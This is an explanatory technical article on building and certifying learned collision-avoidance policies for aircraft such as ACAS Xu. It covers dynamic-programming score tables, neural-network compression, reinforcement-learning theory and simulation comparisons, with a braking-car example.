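# Certifying learned control policies for collision avoidance

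## How collision avoidance policies are built and what it means to certify one

A collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around a vehicle and selects a manoeuvre when a crash threatens. Airliners have carried such systems for decades, and drones, cars and mobile robots now carry them too. The system's policy is the rule that maps the current situation (the state) to a manoeuvre. Engineers can write that rule by hand or have a computer derive it, either by optimising against a mathematical model of encounters or by training on data. A derived policy usually consists of thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer can check one by one, so whoever approves it for use needs other grounds for confidence.

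### From hand-written rules to computed tables

On an aircraft, collision avoidance is the last resort after other safety barriers have failed, as Wagner (2026) explained to the US accident investigation board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The equipment gives two kinds of message. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to another aircraft, and a resolution advisory is an instruction to manoeuvre, which pilots train to follow at once.

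The system in service today is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. The US Congress required it after airliners collided with small aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its logic. TCAS extrapolates both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that still gives enough separation.

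Engineers added many special rules to this simple core over the years. They lost the justification for some of these rules, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One attempt to correct a flaw had unexpected effects in other parts of the logic. The straight-line model also had trouble with pilots who did not behave as assumed. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was ordering a climb. TCAS did not reverse its order for the other aircraft to descend, and the two collided.

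The 2010 report proposed instead that engineers build models of aircraft, sensors and pilots and agree on what counts as a good outcome, and that a computer work out the best advisory for every situation. That proposal grew into the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). RTCA, which writes avionics standards in the United States, has developed the new generation with its European counterpart EUROCAE since 2013, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 147* (2024).

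ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa will replace TCAS II on airliners and keeps the same set of vertical advisories, so crews need no new training. ACAS Xo extends it for operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also order turns. ACAS sXu is for small drones, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that ACAS Xa has approval for European airspace, though no operator has deployed it. The manufacturer ACSS plans to certify Xu equipment in 2027 and Xr equipment around 2029.

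### An encounter in seven numbers

Most of the research on proving a learned policy safe uses the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, which gives turn commands. It considers two aircraft, the ownship (which carries the system) and the intruder. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the seven state variables. The grid sizes below come from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

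| Variable | Meaning | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 41 |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading | 39 |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 12 |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 12 |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | 5 |

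Suppose an intruder is 12,000 ft directly ahead (θ = 0) and flying in the opposite direction (ψ = 180°), with the ownship at 400 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The distance between them shrinks at 1,000 ft/s, so they will meet in twelve seconds if neither changes course or speed. If τ = 0, they have already lost the vertical separation that could prevent a collision.

The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no manoeuvre. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" call for 3 degrees per second. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come closer than a set distance, often 500 ft horizontally.

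### How dynamic programming fills the table

The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions (here the advisories), probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). In collision avoidance the rewards are mostly penalties, with a large one for a near mid-air collision and small ones for disturbing the pilot. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is one reason the state includes the previous advisory, since the reward couldn't otherwise penalize reversing it.

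A value function scores each state by the expected sum of future rewards and penalties under the best possible play. Write V(s) for the value of a state and Q(s, a) for the score of taking advisory a in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The two depend on each other:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = max Q(s, a), taken over all advisories a

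Together these lines form the Bellman equation. The score of an advisory, Q, is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it can lead to. The policy selects the advisory with the highest Q. Some papers, including Boniol et al., store costs instead of rewards and select the lowest, which is equivalent.

Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. The textbook example *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, from algorithmsbooks, is small enough to follow by hand. An intruder approaches head-on, and the aircraft can receive an advisory to climb, an advisory to descend, or no advisory. An advisory changes its vertical speed by at most 1 m/s each second. Random disturbances change it by a further −2, 0 or +2 m/s, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The penalty is 1 if the aircraft are within 50 m of each other at time zero, and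 0.01 for every change of advisory.

Suppose two seconds remain, no advisory is in force, and the aircraft is flying level 49.5 m above the intruder. With no advisory, it will be 51.5, 49.5 or 47.5 m above at time zero. The last two outcomes count as near misses and have a combined probability of 0.75, so the score is −0.75. A climb advisory raises each outcome by a metre, to 52.5, 50.5 or 48.5 m. Only the last is now a near miss, and the score is −0.25 − 0.01 = −0.26. A descend advisory scores −0.76. The computer stores all three scores and records the highest, −0.26, as the value of the state. Once it has done this for every state at two seconds, it uses those values to compute the scores at three seconds, then four, and so on. The finished grid of scores is called the score table.

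The penalties reflect the designer's priorities. With a penalty of 1 for a near miss and 0.01 for a change of advisory, a change is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of a near miss by more than one percentage point. If the designer raised the penalty for alerts, the same computation would produce a system that alerts less often but has a higher risk of near misses.

The method takes little compute even at full scale. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that computing an early ACAS X table for vertical advisories took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and that the table filled about 300 MB. The backward recursion never has to list the possible trajectories, which outnumber the particles in the universe.

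In flight, ACAS Xu estimates the state from its sensors once a second and looks up the advisories' scores at the nearest grid point. Because the sensors are noisy, it uses a weighted set of likely states and selects the advisory with the best weighted total score. With several intruders, it combines the scores for each one. Both steps need the scores, so a list of the best advisory for each state cannot fully replace the table.

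### Why engineers looked beyond the table

Each added variable multiplies the size of a table. Doubling the resolution of the six numerical variables in ACAS Xu would multiply the number of entries by 2⁶, or 64. For the horizontal logic, dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then removed grid points wherever the scores varied smoothly, which shrank the table by a factor of 180. The version that Julian and colleagues studied still held five scores for each of 120 million states and took up more than 2 GB. Boniol and colleagues worked with a larger version, which has a separate table for each of the five previous advisories. Each of those tables covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB.

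Two gigabytes is too much for certified avionics, and approving new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore aimed for less than 120 MB, so that existing equipment could run the system. Memory limits have eased since, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB, still too little for a two-gigabyte system.

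A car braking for a stationary obstacle makes the alternatives easier to compare because it has only two state variables, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. With maximum braking of 5 m/s², the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. That is 10 m at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s.

A score table for this car holds a score for "brake" and one for "coast" at every point of a grid, say every 5 m and every 5 m/s. The table can represent any pattern of scores, but only at the resolution of its grid. A car at 22 m/s and 47 m from the obstacle needs 48.4 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the crash. But the lookup rounds to the entry for 20 m/s and 45 m, where the car could still stop.

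A weighted sum of hand-built features replaces the grid with a short formula. The designer selects quantities that ought to matter, and the computer finds a weight for each. If the features are d and v², two weights are enough to express d − v²/10, which is zero exactly where stopping becomes impossible. If the features are d and v, the weighted sum is zero only along a straight line, so no choice of weights can reproduce that curve. The raw state variables proved to be poor features for the ACAS Xu table. When Julian and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of them to the table, the typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores, so the formula did hardly better than using the average score everywhere.

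A deep network learns its own features from data. It passes the state through several layers of simple units, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the unit then replaces any negative result with zero. The network is therefore a continuous function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and it approximates a curve such as v²/10 with a chain of straight segments. A segment tangent to the curve at 20 m/s gives 60 m at 25 m/s, where the car needs 62.5 m. Deep networks are appealing because they need little storage. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that one set of 45 networks takes about 3 MB.

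Exact compression is also possible. Boniol and colleagues encoded the winning advisories of each table in less than 3 MB as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests on the state. Their diagrams leave out the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

### The safety boundary and the switching boundary

For the car, the safe set (all states from which it can still avoid the collision) consists of every state with d ≥ v²/10. The curve d = v²/10 is its safety boundary. The brakes and the laws of motion determine this curve, so it is the same for every policy.

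A policy's switching boundary is the surface in state space where the policy changes from one manoeuvre to another, in this case from coasting to braking. If a policy brakes fully once d falls to v²/8, its switching boundary at 20 m/s is at 50 m, ten metres before the safety boundary, and the car stops in time. A policy that brakes fully at 35 m whatever the speed brakes needlessly early at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s it brakes too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. This policy's switching boundary crosses the safety boundary at 18.7 m/s, so tests at speeds up to 18 m/s would produce no collisions.

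Plots of a policy show only where the best action changes, so they are easy to misread. In the textbook example, take a level aircraft with two seconds left. At 60 m above the intruder, no disturbance can bring it within 50 m, and the best action is no advisory. At 40 m above, it cannot get clear even with a climb, and the best action is again no advisory, because an alert would add a penalty of 0.01 and change nothing. From 47 to 52 m, the best action alternates several times between climbing and no advisory, an artefact of a disturbance with only three possible values. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the policy from a simplified ACAS X model also gave no alert in the last five seconds before collision, because the model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond.

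The alerting region also has a small notch, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the policy briefly delays the alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. The delay follows from the model, since an early alert could commit the aircraft to the wrong direction, but a reviewer might mistake it for a defect.

The car's safety boundary is sharp because the obstacle stands still and the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². Between two aircraft, the boundary depends on what one assumes about the intruder. The safe set is smaller if the intruder may turn as hard as it can than if it flies straight. Dynamic programming weights the intruder's possible movements by probability and maximises an average, which gives no sharp boundary. The best advisory at 49.5 m still left a one-in-four chance of a near miss. A score table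 therefore does not contain the safety boundary, which must be computed separately under explicit assumptions.

### Testing, verification and certification

Testing runs a policy on a sample of encounters and counts the failures. The ACAS X team, for example, replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters and artificial encounters drawn from statistical models of the airspace. Christensen and colleagues, citing the European regulator EASA, note that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. A table is a partial exception because it rounds every state to a grid point, and a computer can check every entry. A network also accepts values between the grid points, so passing every test on the grid does not show that it behaves correctly between them.

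Verification is a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets a stated property in every case the property covers. For the policy that brakes at v²/8, the proof takes one line, because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in v²/10, which is never more than v²/8. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the same car at 20 m/s needs about 67 m to stop, starts braking at 50 m and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its model of the brakes was wrong for that road, and only measurement could have revealed it.

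Certification is an authority's acceptance of the evidence. Verification may be part of that evidence, but neither one implies the other. Researchers have proved properties of prototype networks that no manufacturer has submitted for approval. Conversely, in a 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues described the core of TCAS certification as simulation studies and flight tests. They expected that core to stay the same for a computed logic, but because engineers might be unable to understand the logic by reading it, the safety community would also need confidence in the method that generated it.

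Good simulation results do not automatically produce such confidence. In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) responded to distrust of directly optimised policies by building their drone system around an adjustable rule that people already trust. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about neural networks, even though their own network did better than the original table in simulation.

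Acceptance of avionics usually starts from a standard, which regulators use as the basis for a technical standard order that sets the minimum performance of a type of equipment. RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, and the FAA (2026) lists it under an order for detect-and-avoid systems that the agency signed in February 2026.

Proofs differ in how much of the system they cover. An open-loop property concerns a single evaluation of the controller, and it holds if a given set of inputs never produces a given output. For example, Boniol and colleagues proved for all five of their tables that the advisory is "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is 8,500 to 62,000 ft directly behind, flying in nearly the same direction and no faster.

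A closed-loop property describes how the vehicle and its controller behave together over time, in this case that they never reach a collision. Proving this for ACAS Xu means showing that no near mid-air collision can happen from any initial state in the range considered, which requires a model of how both aircraft move between advisories.

A controller can satisfy an open-loop property and still fail a closed-loop one. Suppose the car's controller makes one decision per second and satisfies the open-loop property "at 20 m/s and 40 m or less, the output is brake". At 41 m it may still coast. One second later the car is 21 m from the obstacle, the controller brakes as the property requires, and the car crashes at almost 14 m/s. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) traces a similar failure in an aircraft encounter, where the ownship has already cleared the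 intruder's path when the network's advisories turn it back into a near mid-air collision.

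## What learning theory says about features, networks and data

Tables, weighted sums and deep networks also differ in how much data they need. The ACAS X table needed none, because a computer derived it from a model of encounters. Where no such model exists, or the model is too large to solve, the computer has to learn the scores from simulated or recorded encounters, which is called reinforcement learning. Theorists know a good deal about how much data a weighted sum of features needs, but much less about how much a deep network needs.

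### Fitting a weighted sum

A weighted sum scores advisory a in state s as

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₘφₘ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is the list of m features, and w is the list of their weights. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that a score table is a special case. If every pair of state and advisory has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the weights are the entries of the table.

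Each piece of experience consists of a state s, an advisory a, a reward r and the next state s′. From these the computer forms a target, y = r + max Q(s′, a′), using its current estimate of the scores in the next state. It then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between w · φ(s, a) and y. This least-squares fit has an explicit solution:

w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(s, a) y, where Λ = Σ φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ + λI

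The matrix Λ measures how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space, and the small constant λ keeps Λ invertible. Least-squares value iteration repeats the fit from the last decision back to the first, in the same order that dynamic programming fills a table, but every target contains an earlier fit, including its errors.

### What good features buy

Jin and colleagues measured regret, the total reward that a learner loses compared with an optimal policy. They assumed a linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features φ: T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), with μ unknown. Under this assumption, every policy has a linear value function.

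The algorithm is least-squares value iteration with a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The bonus is large for situations unlike any in the data, which steers the learner towards them. After T decisions, in episodes of H decisions each, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(m³H³T), ignoring logarithms, where m is the number of features (the papers write d, which here is the car's distance). This bound does not depend on the number of states. For a table with S states and A advisories, no algorithm can guarantee regret better than order √(H²SAT).

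The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the corresponding numbers of episodes for learning a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. A table needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, and a weighted sum of m features needs at most about m³H⁴/ε². The ACAS Xu table has 120 million states and five advisories, so SA = 600 million. If an encounter lasts 100 decisions (H = 100), the formula for the weighted sum gives the smaller number when there are fewer than about 180 features.

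The result depends on the assumption that the process is linear, which Jin and colleagues admit "could be strong in practice". The braking car violates this assumption for any finite list of features. A linear process can only mix m basic distributions over next states, but a car braking on a dry road reaches exactly one next state, which is different for almost every starting point.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if the true system is very close to linear. If the true probabilities and rewards differ from a linear model by ζ, the guarantee loosens by about ζmH², however much data the learner collects. Here m is the number of features and H is the number of decisions. With 20 features, 100 decisions and an error of 0.1%, the extra term is 200, which makes the guarantee empty because the highest possible total reward in their setting is 100. Reducing the term to 1 would require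 a model accurate to one part in 200,000.

A weaker condition is linear Bellman completeness, which requires that the Bellman update of any weighted sum of the features is also a weighted sum of the features. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) write in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* that this condition covers linear processes and the classic control problem with linear motion and quadratic costs, and that least-squares value iteration can diverge without it.

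The car example shows how demanding even this is. Suppose the score of an action is the stopping margin d − v²/10 that it leaves one second later. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged. Coasting uses up v metres of road, so the margin becomes d − v − v²/10. The features d and v² are enough to represent the safety boundary, but a single update also needs the feature v. Adding v and a constant solves this for each action separately, but taking the higher of two scores can still create a crease that no weighted sum of these features can reproduce.

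Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that adding a feature can also break completeness, because the new feature's own updates must also be linear in the features. They instead assume that every policy's value function is linear, which remains true when features are added, and prove regret of order √(m²H⁶T) over T episodes. Both their algorithm and that of Mhammedi and colleagues require deterministic transitions, so neither covers encounter models with random disturbances or unpredictable pilots.

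### When good features are not enough

Few designers could show that the value function of every policy is linear, or nearly so. In general, it is not enough for the optimal value function alone to have this property.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that a learner may need a number of trial runs exponential in H, even when a weighted sum approximates every policy's value function to within an error of order √(H/m). In their hard cases, the motion is deterministic and known in advance, and only the rewards are unknown. The result carries over to neural networks, since a network can represent any weighted sum. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the choice of training states. Given the right distribution of states, ordinary regression would need only a modest amount of data, but the learner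 cannot know which states matter until it has a good policy.

The problem remains even when the optimal value function is exactly linear. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that any sound planner may need a number of simulator queries exponential in m or in H, whichever is smaller. The construction uses exponentially many vectors in m dimensions that are almost perpendicular. These vectors are the actions available in every state, and the hidden weights equal one of them. That action is better, and the others look nearly alike. Its advantage shrinks exponentially towards the last decision, which is the only one with a noisy reward, so each query gives almost no information about which action is better.

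That construction has an enormous number of actions, whereas ACAS Xu has five. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) narrowed the gap by showing that hard cases remain even when the number of actions grows as slowly as m^¼ or √H. For a fixed number of actions A, the number of simulator queries needed is polynomial in (mH/δ)^A, where δ is the tolerated shortfall. With 20 features, 100 decisions, δ = 1 and five advisories, that quantity is 3 × 10¹⁶, so the polynomial bound is of little practical use. When only the scores Q are linear, the bound also requires deterministic transitions. The paper left open the case of random transitions, where an encounter model would belong.

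These theorems all describe the worst case. They show that the linearity of the optimal scores is no reason to expect collision avoidance to be easy to learn, but they don't show that it is hard.

*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves another lower bound relevant to the switching boundary. For a class of algorithms like that of Jin and colleagues, regret is at least of order m²H³/Δ, where Δ is the smallest non-zero difference between the best advisory and the next best. Two advisories tie at a switching boundary, so this difference can be arbitrarily small just beside it. However, the constant in the bound is 2⁻³³. With m = 20 features, H = 100 decisions and Δ = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is less than five units of reward, while one episode can be worth 100. Theorems of this kind describe how regret grows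 and are not suitable for choosing a sample size.

### How the fitting itself can fail

The bounds above concern the amount of data, but repeated fitting may also never converge. Boyan and Moore demonstrated this in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that crosses a unit square in steps of 0.05, at a cost of 0.5 each, towards a goal in the upper right corner. The minimum cost from the point (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y, which is exactly linear. They applied value iteration to 256 sampled states and fitted a function after every round. With the features x and y, the procedure took over 500 rounds to reach the right answer, and Boyan and Moore considered this outcome lucky. Adding quadratic terms reduced the error of each fit, but the procedure diverged.

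The problem arises in the intermediate rounds. Early on, the computed costs are flat over most of the square and drop to zero near the goal. A quadratic fitted to this shape is too low in the corner opposite the goal. The next round uses that low value, so moving away from the goal appears to have a low cost, and the estimate falls further. The final policy leads the agent away from the goal.

A neural network with 80 hidden units also diverged on a problem in which a slow car must first reverse up one hill to gain enough speed for the next. The optimal cost jumps at the threshold speed, much as the cost in collision avoidance jumps where a crash becomes unavoidable. To prevent divergence, Boyan and Moore accepted a state's cost only after a simulated run had confirmed it. On the car problem, the method produced a policy that was optimal on the 206 states it accepted, and it left out 50 states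 near the jump.

Temporal-difference learning with linear features estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features, adjusting the weights after every transition. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that the weights converge if the learner samples states as often as the policy visits them. The final error is then at most (1 − λα)/(1 − α) times that of the best possible weighted sum, where α is the discount on future rewards and λ, between 0 and 1, is a setting of the algorithm. For α = 0.99 and λ = 0, this factor is 100. For any other sampling distribution, the weights diverge on some problem and set of features.

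Collision avoidance fits this condition badly. A good policy rarely comes near the safety boundary, so the data it generates contain few close encounters. Adding more of them changes the sampling distribution and loses the guarantee. Without them the guarantee holds, but its error measure weights each state by how often the policy visits it. If states near the boundary make up a millionth of the states visited, and every score there is wrong by 1, the full penalty for a near miss, the root-mean-square error is still only 0.001 when all other scores are exact.

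The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that training can diverge when a learner combines function approximation, targets that contain its own estimates, and data collected by a different policy. Deep Q-learning, the standard way to train a network to score actions, combines all three. Replaying stored experience and taking targets from a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally made it stable enough in practice.

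Local features are also safer than global ones. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* proves convergence for methods such as k-nearest-neighbour, which predict an average of stored values and so cannot overshoot them. Sutton (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, responded to Boyan and Moore by using features that each cover a small patch of the state space, and concluded that reinforcement learning can work robustly with function approximation. Sunberg and colleagues, by contrast, failed to get convergence with a few global features for their drone. The ACAS Xu networks avoid the issue because Julian and colleagues fitted them to a finished table, whose entries did not change during training.

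### A deep network as a weighted sum of learned features

Most networks that score actions end in a linear layer. One can therefore read such a network as a feature builder followed by a weighted sum, the view taken in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*. A very small ReLU network for the car's stopping distance makes this concrete:

f(v) = 0.5v + ReLU(v − 5) + ReLU(v − 10) + ReLU(v − 15)

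Its features are v and the three ReLU terms, which bend at 5, 10 and 15 m/s, and its weights are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Training a network fits the positions of the bends to the data.

At 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, f equals the true stopping distance v²/10. Between these speeds, f is linear and the true curve lies below it, so f slightly overestimates the distance. The largest overestimate on an interval of length h is h²/40, which is 0.625 m for h = 5. A single straight line in v is much less accurate. The line with the smallest maximum error over the range, 2v − 5, is off by up to 5 m, and the tightest line that never underestimates, 2v, is 10 m too high at 10 m/s. A linear function of the hand-built feature v² matches the stopping distance exactly.

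Doubling the number of pieces in f divides the error by four. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) cites the general rule that network size grows like ε^(−n/s), where ε is the error, n is the number of state variables and s is the smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives the function has). The car has n = 1 and s = 2. With six variables and the same smoothness, reducing the error tenfold requires a network a thousand times larger. The paper also cites work on the loss of smoothness near decision boundaries, where network size must grow faster as the error shrinks.

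Special structure can avoid this growth. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that, under assumptions on the payoff, a network whose size is polynomial in n and 1/ε can represent the scores. This result doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and the paper calls the theory of deep Q-learning incomplete.

The result closest to the car's v² feature is from Li, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026). In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, they studied a two-layer ReLU network on problems whose scores depend on unknown quadratic functions of the observations. They compared one training step on all the weights with the same step on the last layer alone. With the full step, the response to the quadratic signal was 2(n + 1) times stronger for n variables, or 16 times for seven, so the network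 acquires the feature. On a narrower family of problems, they also proved regret of order n³H^⅓T^⅔ over T episodes.

Their problems are artificial, with observations spread evenly over a sphere. For seven variables, the condition they give for a useful bound requires trillions of episodes per decision in the horizon, even with constants and logarithms left out. This number is so large more because of the proof technique than because of the networks, which in practice learn from far less data. Other work from 2026 relaxes assumptions one at a time. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026), for instance, gives guarantees for deep Q-learning when successive observations depend on each other.

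The bounds for weighted sums assume features that the designer fixed in advance and that satisfy the linearity conditions. A network learns its features from the same data as its weights, so the bounds do not transfer to it just because its last layer is linear. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary network features can produce "misleading confidence". He proposes fitting the value function on data from a random policy, measuring the Bellman error on fresh data, and checking whether the error grows with the horizon. If it does, the features are inadequate.

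In weighted sums and networks, states share weights, so an improvement in one state can make another worse, as the textbook chapter *RL with Generalization* explains. Tables avoid this problem because each entry can be corrected separately. An engineer who retrains a network to fix an overtaking encounter therefore has to check the head-on encounters again. The chapter advises that a linear function usually does better on small problems, provided that someone does the work of finding good features.

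### Why accuracy is not safety

If the car brakes as soon as its distance falls to f(v), it always stops in time at speeds up to 20 m/s, because f is never below v²/10. Subtracting 0.3125 m from f everywhere halves the worst error and reduces the average error from 0.42 m to 0.19 m.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | f(v) (m) | f(v) lowered (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1875 |
| 7.5 | 5.625 | 6.25 | 5.9375 |
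| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.6875 |
| 12.5 | 15.625 | 16.25 | 15.9375 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.1875 |
| 17.5 | 30.625 | 31.25 | 30.9375 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 39.6875 |

The lowered network is the better approximation by either measure, but it makes the car crash. At 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, the car starts braking about 30 cm too late and hits the obstacle at 1.8 m/s. The network leaves too little room to brake at 29% of the speeds between 0 and 20 m/s. Least-squares training would still select it over f, because squared error penalises a metre too much and a metre too little equally.

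Learning bounds have the same limitation. They guarantee that a policy is within ε of optimal only on average over encounters. With a penalty of 1 for a near miss and ε = 0.001, the policy may cause one extra near miss in every thousand encounters and still meet the guarantee, and the theorem does not limit where those near misses occur. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes. For 20 features and 100 decisions, the bound for weighted sums at ε = 0.001 is already 8 × 10¹⁷ episodes. Regret is no better suited to certification, since it adds up losses during learning and is, in Steier's words, "an average-case metric".

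The theorems can help a designer choose between representations and identify training methods that may be unstable. But they assume good features and bound the resources needed for learning, whereas a safety argument for the car must show that f(v) ≥ v²/10 at every speed the car can reach. This inequality holds up to 20 m/s and fails immediately above. At 30 m/s the network outputs 75 m but the car needs 90 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s.

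## Simulation experiments with tables, hand-built features and deep networks

Simulation measures how often a policy lets two vehicles come too close, which learning bounds do not determine. Experimenters usually count near mid-air collisions, alerts and reversals (switches from one turn direction to the other). The counts depend on which encounters the experimenter chose, so rates from different studies are not comparable, and the useful comparison is between policies tested on the same encounters.

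### Copying the ACAS Xu table

The most thorough experiments start from a completed table. In 2016, Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the 600 million scores in the ACAS Xu table. The network needed about a thousandth of the table's storage. Training took four days and 1,200 passes through all 120 million states.

Ordinary squared error was a poor loss for this training because it doesn't account for whether an error changes the advisory. Suppose the table scores "weak left" at −1.0 and "clear of conflict" at −1.2, so weak left is the best advisory. A network that outputs −1.15 and −1.05 gives the wrong advisory, while one that outputs −0.85 and −1.35 gives the right one. Both have the same squared error, since each score is off by 0.15. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which increases the penalty when an error lowers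 the score of the best advisory or raises the score of any other. With this loss, the network matched the table's advisory in 90 to 94% of the states where that advisory is a turn, compared with 72 to 74% with squared error.

In 2018, Julian and colleagues also tried simpler functions. A weighted sum of the seven raw state variables had a typical error of 17.9, compared with 0.92 for the network. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no tests, did better than the weighted sum, but any tree under 100 MB had an error above 3 and gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states. The network gave the wrong advisory in 2% of states, or about 2.4 million grid points. The weighted sum included no features such as time to closest approach, so these results don't show how well a weighted sum of good features would have done.

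Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters and weighted each by how likely it is in real airspace. They found 127 near mid-air collisions per million encounters with the network and 155 with the table. The network also alerted slightly less often and made fewer reversals.

A network trained to copy the table can outperform it in simulation because the table is optimal only for the model that produced it, and only at its grid points. Simulated aircraft fly between those points, where the table's rounding makes its alerting regions jagged. The network's regions have smooth edges that sometimes extend further out than the table's. In one encounter, both policies command a left turn, but the network does so sooner. The aircraft following the network passes in front of the intruder, while the one following the table cannot get clear, switches direction too late to pass behind it, and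 ends up in a near mid-air collision.

This comparison probably overstates the network's advantage. The network was compared with the thinned-out version of the table, and interpolating between grid points might have closed part of the gap. The encounters also concentrated on near misses, where an early alert usually helps. Julian and colleagues caution that alerting earlier often causes unnecessary alerts, and that the network might not alert less in a broader set of encounters. They also tested a different compression method, which changed the best advisory in 6% of grid states, about three times as many as the network did. This method also had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, at 130 per million, but it alerted in 65% of encounters instead of 55%.

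The single large network took about 50 times as long to compute as a table lookup. In 2018, Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory, so the system evaluates only one per state. The small networks ran slightly faster than the table, but their first version was clearly less safe. The figures below come from 10 million encounters and a revised table.

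| Policy | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| Small networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump from the training data | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Final version | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

Two defects explain most of the difference between the first and final versions. One was caused by a jump in the table's scores. To prevent alerts from ending too early, the designers had penalised "clear of conflict" whenever an alert was in force and the projected miss distance was under 4,000 ft. The score fell from about zero to −15 or lower at the edge of that region. A continuous network can't reproduce such a drop, and trying to do so worsened its fit elsewhere, even at close range. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and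 had the software calculate it separately and add it to the network's output.

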